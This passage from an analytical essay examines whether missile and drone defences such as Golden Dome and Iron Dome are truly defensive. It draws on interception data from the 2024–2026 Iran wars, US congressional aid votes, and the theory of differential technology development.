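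American officials reacted much as Chinese officials had reacted to Golden Dome. They worry that an interceptor in orbit could also attack American satellites. It could, because a satellite on a predictable path is an easier target than a climbing missile. Space-based interceptors on either side therefore fail both the design test and the effect test. They could also make each side's satellites a tempting first target in a crisis.

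The test also suggests that inspection would be difficult. Chinese state media had described Shiyan-33 as a scientific satellite, and published accounts disagree on whether it is the size of an SUV or a bus. The radars and silos of 1972 were far easier to identify.

### The dispute

Russia and China describe a danger much like the one in the illustration. In a joint statement in May 2025, they said that American and allied weapons could deliver a first strike, leaving missile defences to stop a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". As CSIS points out in its survey of their reactions, their position is partly hypocritical, because Russia reportedly plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. But Russian officials have made the same complaint about American missile defence for more than twenty years, which suggests that they mean it.

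Peters makes the most convincing case for a shield. A country losing a conventional war might fire a few nuclear missiles at American targets to force Washington to back down, betting that the United States wouldn't respond with all-out war. Threats of retaliation are least believable against small attacks like this, which leaves a gap in deterrence. A shield able to destroy at least 100 missiles would force the attacker either to give up the idea or to launch so many that massive retaliation would follow.

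But a shield of that size could also stop B's 50 surviving warheads. Lamb and Grego estimate that a coercive strike might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, about the size of the retaliation in the illustration. No engineer can build an interceptor that stops such a strike but not the retaliation. Lamb and Grego also expect that, for the next 15 years, the current ground-based system will remain unreliable against more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures.

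Rivals will probably react to Golden Dome even if the shield won't work. Kimball (2025), who heads the Arms Control Association and opposes the project, concedes in *Golden Dome* that Russian and Chinese planners would be smart not to overreact. But Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that rivals respond to what a defence might become, and that a huge budget and an ambitious goal are enough to alarm them. Brown (2025) adds in *What Will the U.S. Golden Dome Missile Defense Mean for Russia?* that Russian strategists must assume the worst when national survival is at stake. Kimball is describing what rivals ought to do, but the history since SDI supports the others' view of what they will probably do. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) similarly concludes that Golden Dome could cause an arms race without providing the protection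 it promises.

Swope and Dalton at CSIS reply that the race is already under way. China has tripled its arsenal since 2020 and tested an orbital bombardment system in 2021, and Russia was fielding new weapons long before Trump's order. They doubt that either country wants a balance, and they argue that the United States should seek superiority through defence. They also repeat the old objection to Jervis that any weapon can be offensive, and that whether it is offensive or defensive depends mainly on how it is used.

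Golden Dome can't have caused the Chinese and Russian programmes that preceded it, but those programmes may have been responses to earlier American defences and the expectation of larger ones. Future warhead counts could help show whether China and Russia are reacting to Golden Dome. Before Trump's order, the Pentagon forecast that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, so meeting that forecast would not be evidence of a reaction, while a jump well above it would be some evidence. Russia has been free to load more warheads onto its existing missiles since New START expired in February 2026, and a sudden increase would also be some evidence of a reaction.

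Lamb and Grego also worry about speed. The defense would have three to five minutes to hit a climbing missile, so much of the decision would have to be automatic, and a mistake could destroy a harmless rocket over Russia during a crisis. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how that can go wrong, and the stakes here are far higher. Swope and Dalton do not address this directly, but they want crisis-management talks with both countries.

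Facini and Stewart propose that the United States limit space-based interceptors if Russia and China limit weapons such as the Poseidon and orbital bombardment systems. The bargain is attractive to Washington because space-based interceptors can't stop cruise missiles, drones or torpedoes, and effective interceptors would push rivals toward those weapons. But China has usually avoided structured nuclear talks, and the October test gives it something of its own to protect.

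### What carries over to drone defence

A nuclear shield is dangerous mostly because it might take away a rival's ability to retaliate. Ordinary attack drones aren't a state's last means of retaliation, so a neighbour that stops every Shahed leaves Russia's nuclear deterrent intact. A country can also withstand some drones getting through. Ukraine stopped about 90 per cent of attacks in March 2026 and kept functioning, but the same rate against 1,000 nuclear warheads would mean 100 explosions.

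The cost argument against missile defence doesn't apply to drone defence either, at least for now, because some interceptors can cost less than the drones they destroy. Better drone defence can therefore be worth buying even if the attacker responds.

The arithmetic of striking first does carry over to drones. Suppose a country has 600 interceptors with a 60 per cent hit rate and faces 1,000 drones. It stops 360, and 640 get through. If it first destroys 700 drones on the ground, it can send two interceptors at each of the remaining 300, and only about 48 get through. Interceptors and attacks on launch sites reinforce each other, so the EU has a sound military reason to combine them, and a neighbour has reason to worry about the combination.

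Attackers also change weapons in both cases, but at very different speeds. Russia took decades to field an answer to SDI and about half a year to switch from propeller drones to jets.

Drones can both threaten nuclear forces and be part of them. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used small drones hidden in trucks to hit Russian strategic bombers at airfields as far away as Siberia. Those bombers are part of Russia's nuclear force, so counter-drone guns around their bases would protect its ability to retaliate, as interceptors around silos did under the ABM Treaty. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed underwater drone that steers itself. A counter-autonomy system that could reliably find and destroy it would weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, so Moscow would have the same reason to fear that system as it has to fear a missile shield.

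## Iron Dome and the wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026

Golden Dome alarms Russia and China because it might stop a nuclear retaliation. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but Israel's missile defences make conventional retaliation easier to survive. Iron Dome, the best known of them, shoots down short-range rockets and is useless against anything on the ground. Israel fires it only at incoming weapons, so it does very well on the design and use tests. Its critics worry about its effect, because a government that expects to stop most of what its enemy fires back may be readier to start a war.

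Iron Dome's radar follows a rocket from launch, and its computer works out where the rocket will land. The battery fires only if people live there. In *The Almost Impenetrable Dome*, Michael Oren puts the price of an interceptor at $60,000 to $100,000 and American funding at $2.6 billion over ten years. Oren was Israel's ambassador in Washington for part of that time and lobbied for the money. The selective firing makes published success rates confusing. In 2012 Iron Dome stopped about a quarter of the more than 2,000 rockets fired at Israel, but about 80 per cent of those it tried to stop. The two figures are consistent if about 31 per cent of the rockets were heading for a populated area.

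### Two opposite claims about shields

Bermant (2026) makes the critics' case in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, arguing that leaders who trust their missile defences see their own attacks as less risky. His main example is June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, confident that it could absorb the retaliation with manageable civilian casualties. The essay appeared on 9 February 2026, while the United States was sending anti-missile batteries to the Middle East. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again nineteen days later.

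The timing makes the essay look prescient, but the June example is weak evidence for its argument. Bermant himself writes that Israel had already destroyed Iran's Russian-supplied air defences, and that this strengthened Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's resolve. A country whose aircraft can fly over its enemy almost unopposed has a strong reason to attack whether or not it has missile defences at home. Only records of the cabinet's deliberations could show how much each factor influenced the decision.

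In *The Only Language They Understand* (2017), the journalist Nathan Thrall argued that Israel has made concessions to the Palestinians mainly when carrying on as before became harder. If he is right, a defense system that makes carrying on easier also gradually removes a reason to compromise, even if it never prompts an attack.

Oren argues the opposite, saying the Obama administration preferred to strengthen Israel's defences because it feared that an invasion of Gaza would kill many Palestinian civilians and that regional wars might draw in the United States. He called Iron Dome "a direct investment in peace". Bermant accepts part of this, crediting Iron Dome with making a ground offensive in Gaza unnecessary in 2012. He also recalls that President Joe Biden reportedly advised Netanyahu to "take the win" after Israel and its partners had stopped nearly all the missiles and drones Iran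 fired in April 2024.

Both claims can be true, because a shield reduces the deaths a leader has to consider both when deciding whether to start a war and when deciding how to respond to an attack. Suppose a barrage would kill 200 people in an undefended country and 28 in one that stops 86 per cent of it. A leader thinking of starting a war now expects 28 deaths from the retaliation instead of 200, so war is easier to choose. If the country has just come under attack, its leader has fewer deaths to answer for and can show restraint more easily. A shield should therefore encourage governments that already want to attack and help those that would rather not to hold back.

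### Egypt's missile cover in 1973

Jervis used an older case, Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973, as a counterexample. Egypt lined its side of the Suez Canal with Soviet missile batteries and guns. On 6 October its army crossed the canal, and the missiles fired on Israeli aircraft that tried to bomb the bridges. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in under three weeks. The batteries fired only at aircraft, and mostly from Egypt's own bank, so one could call them defensive in use even though the offensive depended on them.

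The missiles' range also limited the attack. They covered only some 10 to 15 km beyond the canal, and the first advance stopped within that strip. On 14 October Egypt sent its tanks further east to take pressure off Syria, and lost about 250 of them in a day. Israeli troops then crossed the canal westward and overran missile batteries, which let Israeli aircraft fly over the area again.

Iron Dome protects cities at home instead of an advancing army, so its range doesn't limit how far Israeli forces can go. It also gives neighbours less warning, because its batteries look the same whether Israel is planning a war or expecting one, whereas anyone watching the canal could see missile batteries moving up to the front.

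The American deployment of early 2026 was ambiguous in the same way. When Patriots and other anti-missile batteries arrived in the Gulf, observers in Tehran couldn't tell from the batteries alone whether Washington expected an Iranian attack or was preparing for retaliation after an attack of its own.

### Four campaigns in Gaza

Gaza offers the longest record for checking the claim that Iron Dome lets Israel avoid ground invasions. Israel invaded during the war of 2008–09, before it had the system. Since then it has fought four large campaigns there, and Oren gives interception rates for each.

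| Campaign | Reported interception rate | Ground invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 80% | No |
| 2014 | close to 90% | Yes |
| 2021 | 95% | No |
| From October 2023 | more than 90% | Yes |

Interception rates don't distinguish the campaigns in which Israel invaded Gaza from those it fought from the air. In 2014 Israel invaded largely to destroy tunnels, which Iron Dome can't defend against, and in 2023 it invaded after Hamas fighters had killed about 1,200 people on the ground. The record is consistent with Oren's claim for 2012 and 2021, when rockets were the main threat. But four campaigns are far too few to prove it, and Israel bombed Gaza heavily in all of them. By Oren's figures, about 200 Palestinian civilians and 14 Israeli civilians died in the 2021 campaign.

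Oren also describes a harm that neither side of the argument predicts. On the morning of 7 October 2023, police stopped the music at the Nova festival because of rocket fire, but many people stayed, and some took selfies with the trails in the sky behind them. He thinks the whole country had come to rely too much on Iron Dome and other high-tech defences. If he is right, these defences made Israel slower to act against Hamas, an effect closer to complacency than to aggression.

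Either claim is hard to test directly, because Israel is one country and got its shield everywhere at roughly the same time. The nearest evidence is about how the rocket threat affects voting. Rockets from Gaza gained range over the 2000s, so towns came under threat at different times. In *Terrorism and Voting* (2014), Anna Getmansky and Thomas Zeitzoff compared election results in towns inside and outside the range and found that right-wing parties did 2 to 6 percentage points better inside it. If fear of rockets moves voters towards parties that favour force, a shield that reduces the fear might move some of them back. But the elections they studied came before Iron Dome, and people who still run to shelters several times a day may not feel much safer because of it.

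### How many missiles got through in 2024

Iron Dome played little part in Israel's wars with Iran, though newspapers often credit it with the results. It can't intercept ballistic missiles. Israel uses Arrow-3 to intercept those above the atmosphere, and Arrow-2 and David's Sling within it. American ships help by intercepting missiles in space with the SM-3.

Israel said that 99 per cent of the weapons Iran fired in April 2024 failed to get through. *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) checks such claims by estimating how many missiles actually threatened Israel and how many hit the ground.

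The estimate for April starts from 110 to 130 ballistic missiles. American officials said that about half failed by themselves, which left 50 to 70. Nine or ten reportedly hit Israeli soil, so the defences stopped 80 to 87 per cent of the remaining missiles. The higher figures in the press probably also count the missiles that failed on the way and more than 200 slow drones, nearly all of which aircraft shot down.

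The attack of October 2024 was harder to analyse. Iran launched 181 missiles, about 165 of them successfully. At least 32 hit the Nevatim airbase, but Israel may have chosen not to defend a remote base so that it could save interceptors for the cities. The analysis therefore covered only the Tel Aviv area, where Israel would surely have tried to stop every missile. A wide-angle video filmed from Amman showed 45 to 55 missiles coming down there. Adding five to ten that interceptors might have destroyed higher up, and counting at least nine or ten impacts, gives an interception rate of no more than 80 to 86 per cent.

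The method has clear limits. Neither government has said which missiles it engaged or how many interceptors it fired, some of the craters may come from debris, and the October estimate assumes that the defences went after every missile near Tel Aviv. The result also depends heavily on the area chosen. Adding Nevatim's 32 hits to the ten around Tel Aviv gives 42 out of 165, or an interception rate of about 75 per cent for the whole country. Still, the estimates for the two attacks were nearly the same although they were reached in different ways, which is mildly reassuring.

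If Israel fired two interceptors at each missile, each interceptor hit only 55 to 60 per cent of the time. At 55 per cent, both would miss about 20 per cent of missiles. Fetter and Wright think the damage was light mostly because the missiles typically missed their targets by about a kilometre, people had time to take shelter, and Iran didn't aim mainly at crowded areas. They also see no lesson for the United States, which would face longer-range missiles with decoys, though President Trump cited the Israeli result when he announced what became Golden Dome.

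They do accept that the defences had strategic value, and quote an analyst who thought serious damage would have forced Israel into a wider retaliation. Israel's behaviour only partly supports that view, because the defences made restraint possible both times but Israel held back only once. It replied to Iran's April 2024 attack with a small strike. After the October attack, when the defences did about as well, it replied with a much larger air attack that hit Iran's air defences.

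### June 2025, and the shortage of interceptors

In June 2025 Israel struck Iran first, and Iran fired back roughly 550 ballistic missiles over twelve days. Israel's armed forces reported an interception rate of 86 per cent. Bermant writes that the war killed at least 33 Israelis, wounded more than 3,500 and severely depleted Israel's interceptor stocks.

Israel also relied heavily on American interceptors. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, the United States fired about 80 SM-3s and more than 150 THAAD missiles, which can stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriots can. That is more than two interceptors for every five missiles Iran launched. American forces had received no new THAADs since August 2023.

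The second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In its first month Iran fired about 400 ballistic missiles at Israel and the defences stopped 92 per cent, according to Israeli officials cited by JTA (2026). Some of the improvement over June 2025 probably came from smaller salvoes, since Iran fired about 13 missiles a day, compared with 46 a day in June.

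A ceasefire ended the first phase in April after 39 days, but the ceasefire collapsed in July. The size of American missile stocks is classified, so the figures below are CSIS estimates. Newsroom America's *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) gives the figures for the first phase, and Korte (2026), in *Stars and Stripes*, gives the July stocks.

| | Stock before the war | Used in 39 days | Left in July |
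|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | about 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | about 800 |
| THAAD | about 360 | 190–290 | about 250 |

The Patriot row is plausible, but the THAAD row can't be right. Using at least 190 of 360 would leave at most 170, and CSIS expects no new deliveries before about April 2027. Either the April estimate of THAAD use was too high or the pre-war stock was larger than 360.

The Patriots used in those 39 days were roughly twice the 600 or so that Ukraine has received from all its allies since 2022. CSIS quotes Zelensky's remark that every Patriot fired in the Middle East is one fewer for Ukraine, and Ukraine did run short that summer. Defending cities in the Middle East therefore left Ukrainian cities more exposed, an effect of missile defence that an analysis of only Israel and Iran would leave out. Rebuilding the stocks will take one to four years.

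The interceptor shortage is the best available evidence on whether missile defenses influence decisions to attack. On 25 July 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Trump had shelved plans to escalate against Iran partly because of low interceptor stocks, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026). If low stocks made him hold back, a president with plenty of interceptors is probably more willing to attack. The evidence rests on one newspaper's account of a private decision, and it is unclear how much the low stocks contributed to that decision.

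The start of the war suggests the opposite. The United States and Israel attacked in February, eight months after the June war had depleted their interceptor stocks and just after a former head of Israel's National Security Council had warned that the country's defences would struggle to keep pace with Iran's missile production. A leader who expects defences to fall behind may attack sooner, while they still work. Or the planners may have counted on destroying the missiles before Iran could launch them, in which case the interceptors mattered less to the decision than Bermant thinks.

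### The Gulf states

Israel and the United States started the war, but Iran directed most of its retaliation at other countries. By 1 March it had attacked all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), including Qatar, which was mediating between Washington and Tehran. The Stimson Center, a Washington research group quoted in Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran’s missiles and drones*, said none of the six had sought the war. Several of them host American bases, which Iran named as its targets.

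Jalal, in *83% of Iran-Linked Attacks Struck Arab States*, counted attacks by Iran and its allies from 28 February to 7 April.

| Target | Drones | Missiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 2,221 | 546 | 2,767 |
| Kuwait | 803 | 365 | 1,168 |
| Saudi Arabia | 846 | 85 | 931 |
| Bahrain | 477 | 188 | 665 |
| Qatar | 111 | 205 | 316 |
| Israel | about 765 | 585–600 | 1,350–1,365 |

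The five Gulf states took about 74 per cent of his total of 7,911. The 83 per cent in both headlines is everything except Israel's share, so it also includes Iraq and other countries. His Emirati figures match the government's, which had reached 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones by 10 May.

Some other published totals are unreliable. Wouters gives more than 300 missiles and 2,300 drones for all the Gulf states in the first 12 days, but the defence ministries' statements that Reuters (2026) collected on 3 March already total 538 missiles for four of those states. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* counts 269 missiles for the same date, apparently because its Kuwaiti figures start only on 6 March.

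The defences did well. By 3 March the Emirates had intercepted 172 of the 186 ballistic missiles they detected. Thirteen of the others fell into the sea and one hit land. They also stopped 755 of 812 drones, or 93 per cent, while Qatar stopped only 24 of 39. The drones that got through did a good deal of damage because of their targets. CSIS found that nearly 70 per cent of the weapons Saudi Arabia reported intercepting were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or for oil facilities elsewhere. ACLED, which maps political violence, recorded repeated attacks on Bahrain's refinery, main airport and port.

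Iran also attacked missile-defense radars. Wouters writes that it destroyed an early-warning radar in Qatar worth $1.1 billion and at least two radar components of THAAD batteries, worth $500 million each. CSIS reports only the "possible damage or loss" of several THAAD radars. The United States had received only 13 of these radars, so losing even two would be serious, and extra interceptors could not make up for the loss.

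The US Army sent 10,000 Merops interceptor drones, but Wouters reports that they started to arrive only in the days after the first barrages and that the crews seem to have lacked training. Merops, developed by an American-Ukrainian venture, combines radar and cameras with a small fixed-wing drone that fits on a pickup truck. The drone tracks its target with onboard AI and rams it or explodes beside it. Each costs about $15,000, so all 10,000 cost about as much as 37 Patriot missiles. Ukraine had offered a plan for defence against Shaheds more than six months before the war, but Washington had turned it down.

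CSIS doesn't confirm the number of Merops, but it does confirm that the United States and the Gulf states had too few cheap interceptors. They chased drones with helicopters and jets instead, some firing air-to-air missiles that cost $1 million each. The heaviest day of attacks, 1 March, had also passed before Merops could help. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 867 drones and 339 missiles that day, and between 190 and 392 weapons a day in the following week. Wouters doesn't say how many drones Merops destroyed, so its contribution remains unknown.

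The Gulf matters to the claim that shields encourage attack because the Gulf states, rather than the attackers, suffered most of Iran's retaliation. An Israeli or American leader weighing the retaliation to expect at home could leave out most of what Iran would fire. Geography explains much of this pattern, since Iran's shorter-range weapons can reach Dubai but not Tel Aviv, whether or not Israel has a shield. But a strong shield over Israel does make poorly protected oil facilities nearby more attractive targets. The Gulf states stopped about nine in ten weapons, but that didn't keep them out of the war, and the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain all later struck Iran.

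### Destroying launchers and factories

Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and about 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the 2026 war, according to CSIS. After a week, drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and missile launches by 90 per cent. If defenders intercept 90 per cent of 125 missiles a day, 12 or 13 get through. If launches then fall by 90 per cent, one or two get through, the same result as intercepting 99 per cent of the original 125. The defenders also used fewer interceptors as launches fell, which is the main reason CSIS concluded that the United States had enough for this war.

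American and Israeli strikes on launchers, stockpiles and factories probably caused most of the drop. Israel's armed forces said they had disabled 70 per cent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by day 16. According to CSIS, the strikes on Iran's leaders may also have disrupted its command, and Iran may have been holding weapons back. The Gulf data suggest a mixture of causes, because attacks on Saudi Arabia increased after day 7 and Kuwait reported a resurgence on day 15, which could not have happened if Iran had simply lost its launchers.

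Claims about destroyed launchers also deserve some suspicion. Fetter and Wright recall that in the 1991 Gulf War the coalition diverted up to a third of its planned air missions to hunting Iraq's Scud missiles. The US Air Force's own survey afterwards found no indisputable proof that its aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Fetter and Wright rightly conclude that good missile defence could spare an army such a diversion in a long war, but the aircraft it spares then go back to bombing other targets, much as with Ukraine's F-16s.

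Ukraine has tried the same approach with far fewer resources. In April 2024 it flew converted light aircraft packed with explosives more than 1,000 km to the complex at Yelabuga, where Russia builds its Shaheds. In July 2025 its drones hit the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, which also makes attack drones, and killed three people. Russia's launches still kept growing, reaching a record in March 2026 and a higher one in May. They might have grown faster without the strikes, but how much faster is unknown.

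Debris in the Emirates is weak evidence that Kupol kept working after the Ukrainian strike. CSIS reports that wreckage from March 2026 appears to include a Russian-made Geran-2 with serial markings that point to the Izhevsk plant, but Russia may have built that drone before the strike.

The two campaigns differ mostly in control of the air. American aircraft could fly over large parts of Iran with few limitations and hit 300 to 500 targets a day with cheap guided bombs. Ukraine's drones have to cross defended airspace, and most never arrive. Wouters describes destroying launchers, instead of intercepting what they fire, as potentially more cost-effective but very challenging, because a launcher has to be found and struck before it moves. A government that wants this kind of defence therefore needs a powerful air force, which its neighbours will see as a threat.

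Whether striking an enemy's missiles or factories counts as defence also depends on timing. Ukraine strikes the factories of a country that attacks it every night. Iran was not firing at Israel or the Gulf states when the 2026 war began. The attack on its missiles set off barrages, which further attacks on its missiles then reduced. Supporters of the war would answer that Iran was building missiles faster than Israel could build interceptors, and that waiting would have meant a larger barrage later. The argument is coherent, but almost any government with a strong air force and a worried public could make it.

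### The dispute in Congress

The United States gives Israel about $3.3 billion a year in general military aid, which Israel spends mostly on American arms. It provides about $500 million more a year for missile defences that the two countries develop together, including Iron Dome, Arrow and David's Sling.

In July 2025 Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, proposed cutting American funding for Israel's missile defence. Jewish Insider's *House votes 422-6 to reject MTG bid to cut missile defense aid* (2025) reports that she cited the war in Gaza and the American interceptors already spent defending Israel. The House rejected the cut by 422 votes to 6. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, voted against it because it would have removed Israel's protection without affecting its supply of bombs. Truthout, a left-wing news site, criticised her, arguing that shields like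 Iron Dome let Israel strike others, so no line separates defensive weapons from offensive ones.

The following spring she changed her position and told a meeting of the Democratic Socialists of America that she would vote against funding even defensive weapons, as City & State (2026) first reported. Her reason was different from Truthout's. In a statement that Deseret News (2026) quoted, she still said that Iron Dome had proved critical in protecting civilians, but she thought that Israel could pay for it and that Congress shouldn't fund a government that ignores international and American law.

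The larger vote came on 15 July 2026, on an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, to strip out the $3.3 billion in aid to Israel. The House rejected it by 314 to 104. Massie wanted to spend the money at home and said Israel had often used American weapons on innocent people, according to Mascaro and Lichtenberg's *Washington still voted to send Israel $3.3 billion in aid* (2026). Katherine Clark, the second-ranking House Democrat, voted for the cut and said no country should get a blank check for military aid. Steny Hoyer, a former Democratic leader, said the cut would weaken America against Hamas and Hezbollah. The pro-Israel lobby AIPAC called the aid "lifesaving security assistance" in *House Approves Major Pro-Israel Funding Provisions; Rejects Massie's Amendment* (2026).

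Democrats split almost evenly, with 103 in favour, 98 against and 10 voting "present", according to Jewish Insider. Many who voted no objected mainly to the wording, which barred every use of the bill's funds for Israel and might have affected embassy operations and peace-building programmes. In FMEP's *Members on the Record re*, a collection of their statements, Rosa DeLauro agreed that Israel can buy advanced weapons without American support but wanted to keep supporting Iron Dome, Arrow and David's Sling.

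The two amendments cut different money, so the jump from 6 votes to 104 doesn't show that support for Iron Dome collapsed. About a week after the Massie vote, the House passed a defence bill with $750 million for joint programmes with Israel (Israel National News, *House passes defense bill expanding deep US-Israel tech cooperation*, 2026). In November, Democrats were pressing to remove the bill's measure on joint weapons technology (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026).

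DeLauro and Ocasio-Cortez both think that Israel can afford its own weapons, and they disagree only about aid for Iron Dome. Which of them has the better case depends on how much Israel would spend on interceptors without the subsidy. If it would buy the same interceptors anyway, the $500 million adds no protection and frees the same sum for bombs. If it would buy only $200 million worth, then $300 million of the aid pays for additional defence and the other $200 million is a general subsidy. By Ocasio-Cortez's reasoning, Israel would keep Iron Dome without the aid, so ending the aid would not reduce the danger that Truthout describes.

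The American contribution that most changed Israel's position, the 150 or more THAAD interceptors fired in June 2025, came from outside these votes. At about $15 million each, the price Wouters gives, they cost over $2.2 billion, more than four years of the missile-defence subsidy. Israel could not have bought them from anyone at short notice. If American interceptors do make Israel readier to attack, a president has far more influence over that than Congress, because he decides whether to send them and can attach conditions before a war starts.

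## The proposal to develop defensive technology first

Some philosophers and technologists propose differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. They want people to make this choice while engineers are still working out what to build. Members of Congress, by contrast, argued over whether to fund Iron Dome when it already existed. Most supporters of the strategy have had pandemics and advanced AI in mind. Drone defence is a harder test because engineers work to defeat it, whereas a virus evades a vaccine only by evolving.

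### The strategy in its own texts

Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the idea to the Mohists, a school of philosophers in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught besieged cities how to hold out, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in a 2002 paper on dangers that could end humanity. He has argued that if research continues, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology can provide. Bans would then only delay a dangerous technology, but people could still change the order in which technologies arrive. Wen (2024) quotes his 2019 advice to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate those that reduce risks from nature or other technologies.

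In the 2002 paper, Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it, and he wanted researchers to develop vaccines, sensors and protective gear ahead of biological weapons. He counted a technology that helped attack and defence equally as neutral, or as an advantage if responsible countries developed it. That exception makes the rule much less useful for testing whether a system is defensive, since most governments consider themselves responsible.

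Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for regulators and research funders. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology, and Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of each. Safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself, as a coded lock on a nuclear weapon does. Defensive technology limits the harm without changing the dangerous thing, as seat belts do in cars. A substitute provides the same benefit at lower risk, as solar panels do in place of coal. In air defence, software that refuses to engage ground targets would be a safety technology, a jammer is a defensive technology, and an interceptor that rams its target can be a substitute for one with a warhead. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the approach but kept these categories.

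Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, published his own version in late 2023 in an essay called *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where the d stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. He wants people to build tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying, and that keep people safe even if the wrong people are in charge. According to BeInCrypto, his examples included resilient infrastructure, pandemic response, encryption and tools for democratic government, none of which is a weapon.

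Buterin was uneasy about weapons from the start. In the 2023 essay he accepted that American arms were helping to defend Ukraine, but he thought that general enthusiasm for military technology requires trusting the strongest power to be on the right side of most future wars. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that making every island impossible to attack might be good, and that Ukraine had destroyed much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet very cheaply. But he was very sceptical of military work, since someone who starts it because of Ukraine can't know what the next war will be, and he gave Gaza as an example.

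Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) adds that militaries are the most likely culprits if superintelligent AI ever causes a catastrophe, and that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. Critics had told him that developing defensive technology faster isn't enough if dangerous AI is only a few years away, so he also proposed ways to slow AI development. He would start with legal liability and, if that proved too weak, seek the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The cut would do little about drones, because it would apply only to industrial AI hardware, and drone guidance runs on small, cheap computers.

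Decentralisation matters for weapons too. Buterin wants defence like that of democratic Switzerland, not "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". By that standard, an interceptor designed by a volunteer group and flown by a brigade is closer to d/acc than Golden Dome, which one government would control. But small groups can also misuse the weapons they are able to build.

### A strong version and a weak version

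None of these texts settles how purely defensive a technology has to be. On a strong version of the strategy, a government would build only technology that cannot be used to attack, which means applying the design test before anything is built. On a weak version, it would favour technology that helps defenders more than attackers, and accept that attackers will get some use out of it. Buterin states the weak version as his principle, though the examples BeInCrypto lists come close to the strong one.

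| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Shelters, nets and microphones | Pass | Pass |
| Ground-based jammer | Pass | Pass, as long as attackers depend on radio or satellite signals |
| Interceptor drone | Fail | Probably pass, because an ordinary FPV drone is a cheaper and better attack weapon |
| Guidance software for interceptors | Fail | Doubtful, because attack drones gain a great deal from it |
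| Space-based missile interceptor | Fail | Probably fail, because it could also attack satellites |

The strong version of the proposal is easy to check, but a country under attack could hardly follow it. Ukraine would have had to do without its interceptor drones and most of its guns, since a machine gun on a truck can fire at targets other than drones.

The weak version of the proposal is more realistic, but it requires measuring whether attackers or defenders gain more from a technology, and intuition can be badly wrong about this. Suppose 100 attack drones approach a defended position. Interceptors stop 40, and each of the remaining 60 has a 15 per cent chance of hitting its target, so about nine hit. Then both sides get the same guidance software. The interceptors now stop 80, twice as many as before, but the remaining 20 hit 75 per cent of the time, so the defender takes about 15 hits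 instead of nine.

The attackers' rates are close to what CSIS's interviewees reported for small drones with and without guidance, but the interception rates are invented. With different numbers the defender could come out ahead, and in this example it would break even by stopping 88 drones. Attackers had more to gain because they started from a low success rate. If the defender alone had the software, only three drones would hit, so whichever side has it first gets a large advantage.

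### What the strategy needs in order to work

According to Sandbrink and colleagues, developing defensive technology first works only if people can anticipate, or at least identify, a technology's effects and can influence when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. In a war, the strategy also needs protective technology that arrives in time, that rivals can't easily counter, and whose components don't also help attackers.

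Sandberg's examples suggest that it is hard to recognise a defensive technology in advance. Hiram Maxim, asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it in designing a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining features, or when the technology improves or spreads gradually.

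Interceptor drones are easy to judge because they clearly share much with attack drones. A jammer's features are harmless, and its main side effect comes from how attackers respond. That response is harder to foresee, although Kallenborn and Plichta expected it in 2024. Governments took years to judge missile defence, as the Soviet Union's change of mind before the 1972 treaty shows.

Defensive systems differ in how much of their technology can be reused for attack. An interceptor drone's airframe can't carry enough to make a good attack drone, but its guidance software would work well in one. A jammer has few parts that an attack drone could use. Missile interceptors that hit warheads in space can also hit satellites, and in 2008 an American warship used one to destroy a failing satellite.

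Coded locks and signed software could in principle stop owners from converting a defensive weapon to offensive use, but the people who operate the weapon may resist or bypass them. Sandberg notes that American forces resented the locks on nuclear weapons and took many years to install them fully, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. He adds that security works best when engineers build it in from the start. Crews whose lives depend on an interceptor drone would also resent a lock on its software.

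AI capabilities usually reach the largest spenders first and then spread as costs fall. Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They argue that leading developers can use the time before others catch up to build defences, but warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers even with this head start.

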